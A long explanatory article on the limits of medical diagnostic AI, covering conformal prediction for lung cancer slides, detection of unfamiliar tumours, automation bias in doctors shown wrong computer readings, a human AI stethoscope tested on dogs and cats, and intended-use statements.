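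Statisticians call the condition exchangeability, meaning that the new patient and the earlier ones must be statistically interchangeable. The condition can fail at a hospital with different patients, scanners or stains. The 95% is also an average over all patients. If 20 patients in 1,000 have a rare type of tumour, the method could miss all 20 and still meet the 95% guarantee.

The guarantee fails for the cancer patient in the emergency department, because a set drawn from "heart attack", "heart failure" and "no heart disease" can never contain her tumour. With 94% on one label, the set would probably contain only "heart attack", and the mention of 95% coverage might make it more convincing.

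### TRUECAM on lung cancer slides

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUECAM, a system built around this method. TRUECAM adds to an existing classifier that uses microscope slides to distinguish two main types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. It divides each slide into small tiles and discards those that look typical of neither cancer. It also changes the classifier's network so that the network's uncertainty reflects how much a tile differs from the training examples. If the final set of possible diagnoses contains both cancers, the system gives no diagnosis and a pathologist decides.

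With a widely used image network and 95% coverage, TRUECAM cut the number of misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than four and abstained on about 15. The original network's accuracy of 84.3% suggests there were roughly 90 test patients, so TRUECAM abstained on about one in six.

Stricter coverage leaves far more patients without a single label. At 99% coverage, a version without the tile filter gave a single correct label to about six more patients than a rival method, a gain of 23.4%, which implies about 32 such patients in total. The system must have withheld a single label in nearly two-thirds of cases to reach its very low error rate.

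Even then, 1.9% of its single labels were wrong, about twice the 1% that "99% coverage" suggests. Both figures can be true because coverage counts all patients, including those for whom the system abstained. A set containing both cancers is always right for a patient who has one of them, so all the errors occur among patients who received a single label. A doctor reading a single label therefore needs the 1.9% figure.

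Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when new patients do not resemble the earlier ones, by mixing in an equal number of patients with cancers of other organs. Without a detector for unfamiliar slides, coverage at the 95% setting fell to 47.8%. A drop to about half is expected, because about 95% of the lung patients get a set that includes the right label and none of the other patients do.

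Their best detector had an AUROC of 0.949, but a cut-off that caught 99% of the foreign slides also rejected 39% of the valid lung cases. They therefore added a correction that enlarges the sets when more foreign slides are likely to go undetected, which restored coverage to about 95%. A set containing both lung cancers is still wrong for a bladder cancer, but it sends the slide to a pathologist.

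These figures come from the preprint. According to Vanderbilt-Ingram Cancer Center, the journal version appeared in June 2026 and added slides from a hospital in Hong Kong and tests on cancers of other organs, such as the breast and kidney.

### Unlisted tumours that score above 0.9

The methylation classifiers have the same weakness as the lung system, because they do not always give an unlisted tumour a low score. Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, report on 33 tumours from clinical practice at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital. All 33 were of types missing from the training data, and the hospital's classifier had failed on them. A neural network for methylation data gave 14 of the 33 a score above 0.9.

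Because Alom and colleagues chose known failures, 14 out of 33 does not estimate how often unlisted tumours pass the cut-off. The network also differed from Capper and colleagues' random forest. Still, the result shows that a high score from a methylation classifier does not establish that the tumour's type is on the classifier's list.

Their remedy uses the network's features, here a list of 500 numbers, instead of the score. For each class, they find the single direction that best describes its members' features. For example, with only two features, class members at (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3) lie along one line. A new sample at (8, 4) fits that line even though it is further out, while one at (1, 5) points in a different direction. The detector flags any sample whose features do not line up with the direction of any class.

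They trained one network on sarcomas, which are cancers of bone and soft tissue, and tested the detector with brain tumours as the unfamiliar cases. They then did the reverse.

| Familiar tumours | Unfamiliar tumours | AUROC | False positive rate at a 95% true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcomas | Brain tumours | 0.976 | 6.9% |
| Brain tumours | Sarcomas | 0.957 | 13.4% |
| Sarcomas | 33 clinical samples | 0.976 | 6.5% |

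These results are much better than the skin detectors' results on near cases, but the first two tests are easier, since sarcomas and brain tumours usually come from different tissues. A simpler method that measures the distance to the nearest training samples did almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.974 and 0.951.

The clinical test is more convincing. Most of the 33 samples scored far above the familiar sarcomas on the detector's scale, so the detector must also have separated most of the 14 confident errors from those sarcomas. However, Alom and colleagues ran this test on the sarcoma network, and the brain-tumour network has had no comparable test. Close relatives of listed diseases are again the hardest cases. Alom and colleagues note that the clinical samples their detector accepted as familiar were closely related to listed tumours and had similar genetic causes.

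### The price of "no match", and who acts on it

Every cut-off leaves some patients unlabelled even though the classifier covers their disease. In *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, the Heidelberg classifier assigned a subclass to 59% of 75 children at a cut-off of 0.9 and to 68% at 0.84. Lowering the cut-off gave seven more children a label, but the figures do not show how many of those labels were right.

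Some useless answers aren't counted as "no match". *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool* reports that version 12.8 matched 82.8% of 163 children's tumours to a family. That figure excludes another 19 samples from children with tumours, which the classifier labelled as control tissue, probably because they contained too few tumour cells. Including them lowers the share to 74%.

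A "no match" result can therefore mean an undescribed disease, a poor sample or an unusual example of a common tumour, and each needs a different response. Laboratories also define the term differently. Capper and colleagues use it for any score below 0.9, while *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* reserves it for scores below 0.3. In a series of 240 children's tumours in *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, 5% scored below 0.3 and another 17% scored between 0.3 and 0.84. The classifier's abstention rate in this series is therefore 5% or 22%, depending on how the pathologist treats the middle group.

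The classifier's automatic report makes it easy to mistake a middling score for a diagnosis. According to *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*, it lists every class that scores above 0.3. A tumour with a top score of 0.6 has no match by the 0.9 rule, but the pathologist sees a disease name beside the score. Such a score can be a useful hint if the sample is diluted with normal cells and other tests agree, but a busy reader may be tempted to accept the only disease listed.

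Alom and colleagues suggest following up a tumour their detector flags with a specialist pathologist's review, a different kind of molecular test, or a meeting of the hospital's tumour experts. Brain-tumour laboratories can do this because they have stored tissue, and the pathologist usually has a diagnosis from the microscope to fall back on. A doctor who suspects a blocked artery has only minutes, so a "no match" from the heart tool would have helped the woman with cancer only if the hospital had already decided what to do next, such as a bedside ultrasound scan.

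## Doctors who are shown a wrong computer reading

The woman's doctor could have overruled the heart tool because he knew about her cough and weight loss. Researchers have given doctors computer readings with errors to see how often the doctors overrule them.

Challen cites an early ECG experiment, which Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti published in 2003. Thirty residents (doctors in training) read 23 ECGs, with or without a diagnosis from rule-based software, and the software's errors swayed them.

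Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, describe a larger experiment at a Czech hospital. Thirty doctors in specialist training, half of them in cardiology, read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round they saw only the ECGs. In another, they also saw one suggested diagnosis for each ECG, and half of these suggestions were wrong. In the last round, they saw four suggestions for each ECG, one of which was right.

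When the single suggestion was right, the cardiology trainees agreed with it 89.6% of the time and the others 87.5%. When it was wrong, the trainees still agreed 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%. Together, the two groups accepted about 550 of 1,500 wrong suggestions. Some doctors would have made the same mistakes unaided, but both groups were less accurate with a wrong suggestion than with none.

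Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, reported the drop in accuracy as 43.20% for the cardiology trainees and 58.95% for the others, apparently from the same 9,000 readings. Their abstract doesn't give the baseline. If they measured the drop from accuracy when the computer's suggestion was right, the figures combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of helpful advice.

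Cardiology trainees who read an ECG correctly were slightly less confident when the computer's suggestion was wrong, rating their confidence at 7.76 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.40 when the suggestion agreed with them.

### From the printout to the treatment

A wrong computer reading can change what a doctor does without changing how the doctor reads the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents heard a short case and took a handout from a concealed stack. Every handout showed the same ECG, but some also included a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

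The false reading made no significant difference to how the residents interpreted the ECG. But 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow such as the stenting done on the man with lung cancer, compared with 10% of those who didn't. Even among residents who had diagnosed ischaemia themselves, 54% of those who saw the false reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who didn't. The printout may have made them confident enough to recommend it. The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other ECGs.

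Doctors also accept wrong readings when treating real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a study of Swedish primary care, covers 988 patients whose ECGs were read by software as showing one of these two rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Physicians left 36 of those errors (40%) uncorrected, which is close to the rate at which the Czech trainees accepted wrong suggestions. Twelve patients received anti-clotting drugs they did not need.

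### How much experience protects

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published a mammography experiment that the review *Augmentation or erosion* treats as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

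*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller test, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans with and without AI markings. The table shows how often they rated a scan as normal when the AI had raised a false alarm and when they read without the AI.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Brain scans rated normal, false AI alarm |
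|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but only the brain-scan study found a group that the false alarms did not affect. That group seems to have had only three people, so the mammography result is more reliable. In the mammography study, 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, a rate few hospitals would tolerate in a real product. But readers who follow a tool with that many errors are unlikely to be more sceptical of a more accurate one.

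Records from everyday practice don't show a steady benefit from experience either. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* analysed 159,630 ECGs and found that physicians changed about 30% of the automated readings. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The study describes this as an increasing trend, but the most experienced group's rate is close to the least experienced group's.

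### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can recommend any diagnosis and argue for it fluently, which might make its errors harder to resist. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such errors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

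Reviewers scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians averaged 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with the errors.

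That second figure averages three altered cases with three unaltered ones. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the physicians who received planted errors were right in about 62% of the altered ones. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

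The control group had good advice rather than no advice, so the trial can't show how the misled physicians would have done alone. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result doesn't depend on how often ChatGPT-4o makes mistakes. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes could still mislead a doctor when it makes one.

### Why doctors accept the label

Novotny and colleagues attribute their results to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion. A doctor who reads "heart attack" before looking at the ECG starts from that idea and looks for reasons to move away from it. The inexperienced readers in the brain-scan study behaved this way. When shown a false alarm, they gave higher ratings on a scale of how strongly they suspected an aneurysm.

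Doctors can also end the search too early, which accounted for most of the six weeks the woman lost. Most of these experiments can't detect this because participants only had to interpret an image. The Czech trainees, for example, couldn't investigate a patient's history or order a CT scan. The language-model trial, however, gave credit for contrary evidence and sensible next steps, so participants may have lost some points because they ended the search early.

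There is little evidence that time pressure leads doctors to accept wrong readings. The Czech trainees had no time limit and still accepted more than a third of the wrong suggestions. In the study of 159,630 ECGs, physicians changed the automated reading more often outside normal hours, which is not what we would expect if tired staff simply accepted the machine's reading. But cases may be harder during those hours, and none of these experiments varied the time allowed.

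### When deferring to the tool pays

A doctor may also follow a tool because it is usually right, and this can be rational. Suppose the tool is right for 95% of patients and the doctor for 85%. Over 10,000 patients, a doctor who always defers to the tool gets about 9,500 right instead of 8,500.

Disagreement alone isn't a good reason to overrule the tool. If the question has only two possible answers and the two make their errors independently, the probability that the tool is right when they disagree is

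$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.15}{0.95 \times 0.15 + 0.05 \times 0.85} = 0.77$$

They disagree about 1,850 of the 10,000 patients, and the tool is right about 1,425 of those.

We can apply this to the hypothetical test, in which the tool was wrong about all ten tumour patients. We assume the doctor's unaided accuracy is still 85%, which is generous because these tumours look so much like heart attacks.

| Patients | Number | Tool right | Doctor right alone | Effect of always deferring |
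|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours that disturb the ECG | 10 | 0 | 8.5 | −8.5 |
| Everyone else | 9,990 | 9,490 | 8,491 | +999 |

A doctor who defers to the computer makes about 990 more correct diagnoses overall, but misdiagnoses almost every tumour patient they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly. The doctor will not discover this problem from experience, because such tumours are rare and the patient may be under someone else's care by the time a scan finds one.

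Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether doctors should defer to the tool, even where unfamiliar diseases are common. If a share $u$ of patients have a disease the tool always gets wrong, its overall accuracy is $0.95(1-u)$, which falls to the doctor's 85% only when $u$ reaches 10.5%. At the hypothetical lung clinic, where one patient in ten has such a tumour, a doctor who always defers would still be right slightly more often, in 85.5% of cases rather than 85%.

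These sums treat all errors as equally bad. With ten tumours in 10,000 patients, always deferring to the tool is worse than never deferring only if a missed tumour is more than about 118 times as bad as an ordinary error. But the doctor could overrule the tool only when a patient has a warning sign, such as unexplained weight loss. Suppose 500 patients have one, including all ten with tumours. Relying on the doctor for those 500 loses about 49 correct diagnoses among the 490 without tumours and gains 8.5 among the ten with them. That is worthwhile if a missed tumour is more than about six times as bad as an ordinary error. Ordering an ultrasound for these patients instead of trusting either reading would probably lose fewer correct diagnoses.

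The doctor's unaided accuracy of 85% may not last, either. Challen warns that people trained with decision support may never learn to work without it. If unaided accuracy fell to 75%, always deferring to the tool would be more accurate on average as long as fewer than 21% of patients were outside its range. Fewer doctors would also be able to spot those patients.

### Good advice that doctors ignore

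Doctors also reject correct advice. A statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls this algorithmic aversion and warns of it alongside automation bias. The Czech trainees did not accept about one in nine correct suggestions.

*Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, a randomised trial from late 2023, is the best-known example. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 physicians was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those who had only conventional resources, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access therefore got little of the benefit it could have provided, although some may have prompted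 it poorly rather than ignored good answers.

This evidence complicates any attempt to make doctors more sceptical. In the worked example, if a general warning led the doctor to ignore the tool altogether, about 990 correct diagnoses in 10,000 would be lost. A useful remedy has to make doctors doubt the tool mainly when it is wrong.

### Remedies aimed at the doctor

One proposal is that doctors record their own reading before they see the tool's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared readers' diagnoses of X-ray examinations before and after AI feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. The harm is much smaller than in the mammography experiment, but the readers and images were different and the study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so the order of reading may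 explain little of the difference. The doctor in the invented case also had his own suspicions before he saw the label, and he still dropped them.

Another is to display how certain the tool is. Knoery, Bond and colleagues tested this in *SPICED-ACS*, an online survey in which 91 clinicians judged whether each of 36 ECGs showed a STEMI. Most of the ECGs came with a percentage described as the computer's certainty of a STEMI. The researchers had invented the percentages, so a high one could accompany a normal ECG.

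| Certainty shown | Share of readings correct |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Low (0–20%) | 81% |
| Medium (30–60%) | 75% |
| High (80–100%) | 65% |

These shares follow from the published counts and odds ratios. Only the fall with a high percentage was statistically significant. According to the abstract, showing a certainty figure improves accuracy, but in the paper's own counts clinicians were right less often with a figure (1,868 of 2,535 readings, or 73.7%) than without one (574 of 727, or 79.0%). Some of the gap may come from harder ECGs in the high-percentage group. Still, the result is worrying for the heart tool, whose 94% is in the range where accuracy fell most.

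Novotny and colleagues recommend showing doctors several possible diagnoses, which they argue prevents them from fixing on one answer. Both groups of trainees were most accurate in the round with four suggestions. But one of the four was always right, and picking from a list is easier than naming a disease unaided. The trainees were also seeing the ECGs for the third time. A list of four heart diseases would still have left out the woman's cancer.

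Explanations of AI predictions have helped doctors little in the available tests. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The study tested whether explanations help on average, not whether they expose errors.

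*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* addresses that question more directly. A language model's answers helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased answers removed much of the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. This is understandable because a model can give a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis. For example, an explanation of the woman's "heart attack" label would probably have cited her raised ST segment, which was real.

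Training doctors to catch AI errors is a popular safeguard with limited evidence behind it. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and the planted errors still misled many of them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they receive such training, but that work concerns the benefit of good advice, not whether doctors catch errors.

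The most promising result comes from a warning specific to each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

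Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). They received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The errors may also have been unusually easy for the three rating models to catch, because the researchers had inserted them on purpose. Errors that all the models share would be harder to catch. If a hospital checked the heart tool against three other ECG programs trained on similar cardiology files, all three might make the same wrong diagnosis of a heart attack, and the woman's doctor would see a green light beside it.

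## An AI stethoscope made for people and used on cats and dogs

In Wevolver's *AI-Enabled Stethoscope Can Miss the Beat in Pets* (2026), Kursten Pierce, a veterinary cardiologist at North Carolina State University, says that vets were second-guessing themselves because of readings from AI-enabled stethoscopes. These stethoscopes use AI trained on human data. Pierce and three colleagues tested one on pets and published the results in the *Journal of the American Veterinary Medical Association* in August 2026.

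### Two murmurs out of 22

The device was the Core 500, an Eko Health product according to Vet Candy's *The AI Stethoscope Heard a Murmur. A Fourth-Year Student Heard It Better*. It records heart sounds and an ECG, and its app reports the heart's rhythm and whether there is a murmur. A murmur is an extra sound, often a whoosh, made by turbulent blood flow between the two thumps of a heartbeat. It can be a sign of a leaking or narrowed valve.

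Improve International's *Study highlights limitations of human AI stethoscope use in cats* gives the fullest account of the method. The team enrolled 54 dogs and 51 cats that came to the university's teaching hospital between August and December 2025. A board-certified cardiologist, a cardiology resident and a fourth-year veterinary student examined each animal, and the device took readings at four places on the chest. Every animal also had a six-lead ECG, and some had an ultrasound scan for clinical reasons.

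| | Murmurs in dogs | Murmurs in cats | Atrial fibrillation in dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with the finding, according to clinicians | 38 of 54 | 22 of 51 | 6 of 54 |
| Found by the device | 33 | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | 7 | 0 | 22 |
| Sensitivity | 86.8% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Specificity | 56.3% | 100% | 54.2% |
| PPV | 82.5% | 100% | 21.4% |

Some of these figures, including the PPVs and the specificity for cats, follow from the published counts.

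Despite the device's perfect specificity in cats, a "no murmur" result gave the vet almost no information. The device reported no murmur in 49 cats, but 20 of them (41%) had one, compared with 43% of all the cats tested. It detected only 2 of the 22 cats with murmurs. Although the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends only from about 1% to 29%.

The students found nearly two-thirds of the murmurs in cats and matched the device in dogs. Wevolver also reports that experienced clinicians outperformed the device, but the study's design guaranteed that result. According to dvm360's *Study evaluates human AI-enabled stethoscope performance in dogs and cats* (2026), the clinicians' assessment was the reference standard, so any disagreement counted as an error by the device.

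Missing a murmur also doesn't always mean missing a disease. McDonald, Novo Matos and colleagues (2024), in *A machine‐learning algorithm to grade heart murmurs*, found murmurs in 30% of dogs whose hearts were normal on ultrasound, and nearly all of these murmurs were soft. The Core 500 was better at finding louder murmurs in dogs, and those graded 3 or above on a six-point scale had about 15 times the odds of detection. Vet Candy reports this as "fifteen times more likely", which is a different claim. For example, if the device found 60% of the softer murmurs, 15 times the odds would mean finding 96% of the louder ones.

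The rhythm results were poor in a different way. The app diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 28 dogs, an unclassified arrhythmia in 21, and reported only a poor signal for the other five. It never reported a normal rhythm, although the clinicians had found no arrhythmia in 30 of the dogs. The heart tool lacks the answers "unclassified" and "poor signal", which let the software avoid naming a rhythm it doesn't recognise. These answers help only if the software gives them for unfamiliar cases. The app gave them for 26 dogs but still falsely diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 22 others.

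### Fast hearts and uneven ones

The two cats whose murmurs the device detected had the slowest heart rates of all the cats, at 120 and 155 beats per minute. At 155 beats per minute, each heartbeat lasts 0.39 seconds, compared with 0.86 seconds for a person with a pulse of 70. A murmur has less than half the usual time to sound between the thumps, and patterns learned from human hearts may not fit. But these two murmurs were also loud, at grades 4 and 5, and the researchers suggest that the device may pick up only the most prominent ones. Two cats are too few to separate the effects of heart rate and loudness. The researchers add that the device is larger than an ordinary stethoscope, which may make it hard to position on a small animal.

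The cut-off may also explain the missed murmurs. A program with no false alarms and very few detections could generally be scoring cats with murmurs above cats without them, but with the cut-off set too high. That would be much easier to fix than a program that can't detect the murmurs at all. The published counts fit either explanation, and only the raw scores could show which is right.

In dogs, the main problem was that the device mistook sinus arrhythmia, a normal variation in heart rhythm, for atrial fibrillation. It did this in nine of the 13 dogs with sinus arrhythmia. A healthy dog's heart often speeds up as the dog breathes in and slows down as it breathes out. Atrial fibrillation also makes the gaps between beats uneven, but without that regular link to breathing, so software that relies heavily on uneven gaps would confuse the two. Sinus arrhythmia is a mimic like the woman's tumour,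 but it needs no treatment.

Training on human data may not explain all of these false alarms. *Evaluation of a new smartphone-based digital stethoscope* (Vezzosi, Alibrandi and colleagues, 2023) also found that an expert reading traces from an earlier device overdiagnosed atrial fibrillation in dogs and cats but missed no cases. Traces recorded through a stethoscope may make this mistake easier, whether a person or an AI reads them. However, Jake Johnson, the 2026 study's first author, described the Core 500's ECG tracing as "genuinely good quality".

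A program trained on people can still work on animals. McDonald and colleagues took a neural network that had learned to detect murmurs in human recordings and tested it on dogs, though not on cats. It had an AUROC of 0.870. When they retrained it on half of their 756 dogs and tested it on the other half, the AUROC averaged 0.926 across 50 different splits. They had expected the network to transfer fairly well because human and dog hearts are physiologically similar.

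At one cut-off, the retrained network had a sensitivity of 87.9% and a specificity of 81.7%. The Core 500 found about the same share of murmurs in dogs but had a specificity of 56.3%, which suggests that training on dog data mainly reduces false alarms. The comparison is rough because the North Carolina study included only 16 dogs without a murmur, so the Core 500's true specificity could plausibly be from 30% to 80%.

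Eko Health has since helped to produce a program for dogs. Its partner, Boehringer Ingelheim, reports that the companies trained and validated the program on more than 4,000 recordings of dogs' hearts and that its sensitivity and specificity both exceed 95%. These are the companies' own figures for murmurs associated with structural heart disease. That category probably excludes many of the soft, harmless murmurs that are hardest to hear, so the figures can't be compared with the Core 500's 86.8%.

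### What an intended-use statement covers

The maker of a medical device must state its intended use, meaning the patients, inputs and decisions it is for. The *EAS User Manual* contains a typical statement for Eko's heart-analysis software, and AccessGUDID's *Eko Analysis Software*, an entry in the official US device database, has almost the same text. The accounts of the pet study don't establish that the researchers used the version these documents describe.

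| Part of the statement | What Eko's text specifies |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults over 18 |
| Input | Heart sounds and an ECG recorded together |
| Output | Suspected murmurs, atrial fibrillation, normal rhythm and some heart timings |
| Stated limits | Does not tell kinds of murmur apart or identify other arrhythmias |
| Role in the decision | Supports a physician, who must check the reading; not a sole means of diagnosis |

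Using a device for a purpose its intended-use statement doesn't cover is called off-label use. A vet who runs this software on a cat is using it off-label, even if the recording is perfect and the vet checks every reading.

The statement also determines how much evidence the maker needs. In May 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Core 500 hardware as "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market. The clearance letter, FDA's *CORE 500 Digital Stethoscope* (2023), limits that finding to the stated indications for use. The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly requires clinical evidence for the purpose the maker states, and requires the maker to keep collecting data on safety and performance after the device goes on sale. A company that says its device is only for adult humans therefore has no duty to find out how it performs on cats. This is reasonable,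 since nobody could test a device on every possible patient, but users may never open the document that states the limits of the evidence.

FDA's *CORE 500 Digital Stethoscope* (2024) describes hardware that clinicians or lay users can use to amplify body sounds and record a three-lead ECG. According to Eko Health's *CORE 500™ FAQ*, the FDA clearance for the stethoscope and its app includes children, while the clearance for the AI covers only adults. The same page says that the clearance is for human patients, but that the Core 500 can also be "safely used on animals", subject to conditions. This is plausible for the stethoscope itself, because listening to a cat's chest does the cat no harm. But a busy vet could easily take it to mean that the AI's "no murmur" result is also reliable in animals.

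### A warning in the manual or a check in the software

Some warnings rely on users to recognise the cases they need help with. Eko Health's *EMAS user manual*, which covers a separate murmur program for children and adults, advises against using the software on patients whose hearts the physician struggles to hear through the stethoscope. A physician would most want a second opinion on those patients. The manual also warns that accuracy may suffer if the patient is obese or has loud lung sounds, but it leaves the physician to judge how loud is too loud.

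A technical check doesn't depend on the user's memory. The simplest would require the user to enter the patient's species and age before the app gives a result. The app could also withhold its murmur result above a set heart rate. The two lowest heart rates among the cats in the study were 120 and 155 beats a minute, so a limit of 150 would have withheld the result for 50 of the 51 cats, including all 20 whose murmurs the app missed. The result for the remaining cat would have been correct.

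We chose that limit after seeing the results, so it would need testing on other animals. It would also withhold results from some people, since untreated atrial fibrillation can push an adult's heart rate above 150 beats per minute. Drawbacks like this are probably one reason makers rely on warnings. A compulsory question about the species slows every examination, even though the great majority of patients are adult humans. Without that question, the software receives only a sound and an electrical trace, with no species label. A statistical detector of unfamiliar inputs could look for signs of an animal in the recording, but it would also make errors.

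The invented woman with cancer would pass nearly all of these checks.

| Check | A cat in the study | The cancer patient |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient an adult human? | Stopped | Passes |
| Is the recording clear enough? | Passes if the recording is good | Passes |
| Is the heart rate below 150? | Stopped in 50 of 51 cases | Probably passes |
| Does the patient have symptoms of heart disease? | Depends on the cat | Passes |

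If the heart tool's statement covers adults with symptoms of a possible heart attack, her doctor is using it as the maker intended. Her case would then be more serious for the maker than the cats are for Eko Health, which can fairly reply that it never offered its AI for cats.

The maker could try to exclude her from the intended-use statement by limiting the tool to patients with heart disease, but the doctor would then need to know the diagnosis before using the tool to find it. An exclusion for patients with known cancer could be enforced, but her doctors didn't know she had cancer, and cancer patients have heart attacks too. It would be more useful to check for warning signs such as unexplained weight loss and, if there were any, replace the confident label with advice to scan the heart. To design that check, the maker would have to know that tumours can imitate heart attacks, and its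 intended-use statement should then oblige it to test the tool on patients with such tumours.

### Errors that leave no report

In the US and the EU, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. A wrong diagnosis is harder to report than a broken part because someone has to discover the error and then connect it to the software. False alarms are more likely to be discovered. The European Society of Cardiology describes a plan for an AI stethoscope used on people, in which patients flagged in primary care then have an ultrasound scan. The scan would reveal a false alarm, but a patient whose murmur the device missed would not be scanned. Clinicians found the errors in the 20 cats only because they examined every animal, whatever the device had reported.

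Public incident databases don't fill this gap well. OECD's *AI-Enabled Stethoscope Misdiagnoses Heart Conditions in Pets* classifies the North Carolina study as an AI incident, on the grounds that the device's errors directly harmed animals' health. The published accounts describe wrong readings but no harmed animals, and specialists had examined every patient themselves. The entry's AI-generated summary also states that the device did worse than the students, although they tied on murmurs in dogs. A count of such entries would include this supervised experiment but leave out a cat sent home because its vet believed a wrong "no murmur" reading.

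The error in the woman's case did come to light. But unless one of her doctors traced it back to the first ECG, the hospital would probably record it as a late cancer diagnosis, and the heart tool's maker would never learn of the error.

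## Do broader diagnostic systems solve the problem?

The remedies discussed so far all leave the heart tool with three labels. A more radical remedy would replace it with a system that reads the patient's whole record and covers thousands of diseases. It could have connected the woman's cough and weight loss with her breathlessness, and its possible answers would have included cancer.

KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a case that shows the appeal of broader systems. A patient at a Boston hospital had a blood clot in the lungs, improved at first and then got worse. The doctors suspected that the medication was failing. An OpenAI model that read the same record picked out a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and this turned out to explain the decline. A tool limited to three heart diagnoses could not have identified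 lupus. In the study behind the report, the model did better overall than two experienced physicians on real emergency records, using only text.

### From symptoms to a ranked list

DeepRare, which a team in Shanghai published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the best-known broad system for rare diseases (those affecting fewer than 1 in 2,000 people). According to NDTV Profit, its central language model directs more than 40 specialised programs and tools.

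A doctor can enter ordinary notes, standard symptom terms or a file of genetic data. One program extracts the symptoms from the notes. Others match them with known diseases, search the medical literature for similar patients and analyse any genetic variants. The language model uses the results to suggest possible diagnoses, checks these against what the searches found and revises them. It then produces a ranked list of diseases, with references for each step of its reasoning.

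The developers tested DeepRare on 6,401 cases. Sixth Tone's *China's DeepRare AI Aims to Speed Rare Disease Diagnosis* reports that with symptoms alone, DeepRare ranked the right disease first 57.18% of the time, about 24 percentage points above the previous leading model. With genetic data, it reached 69% in one group of patients, compared with about 56% for Exomiser, an established tool for finding disease-causing variants.

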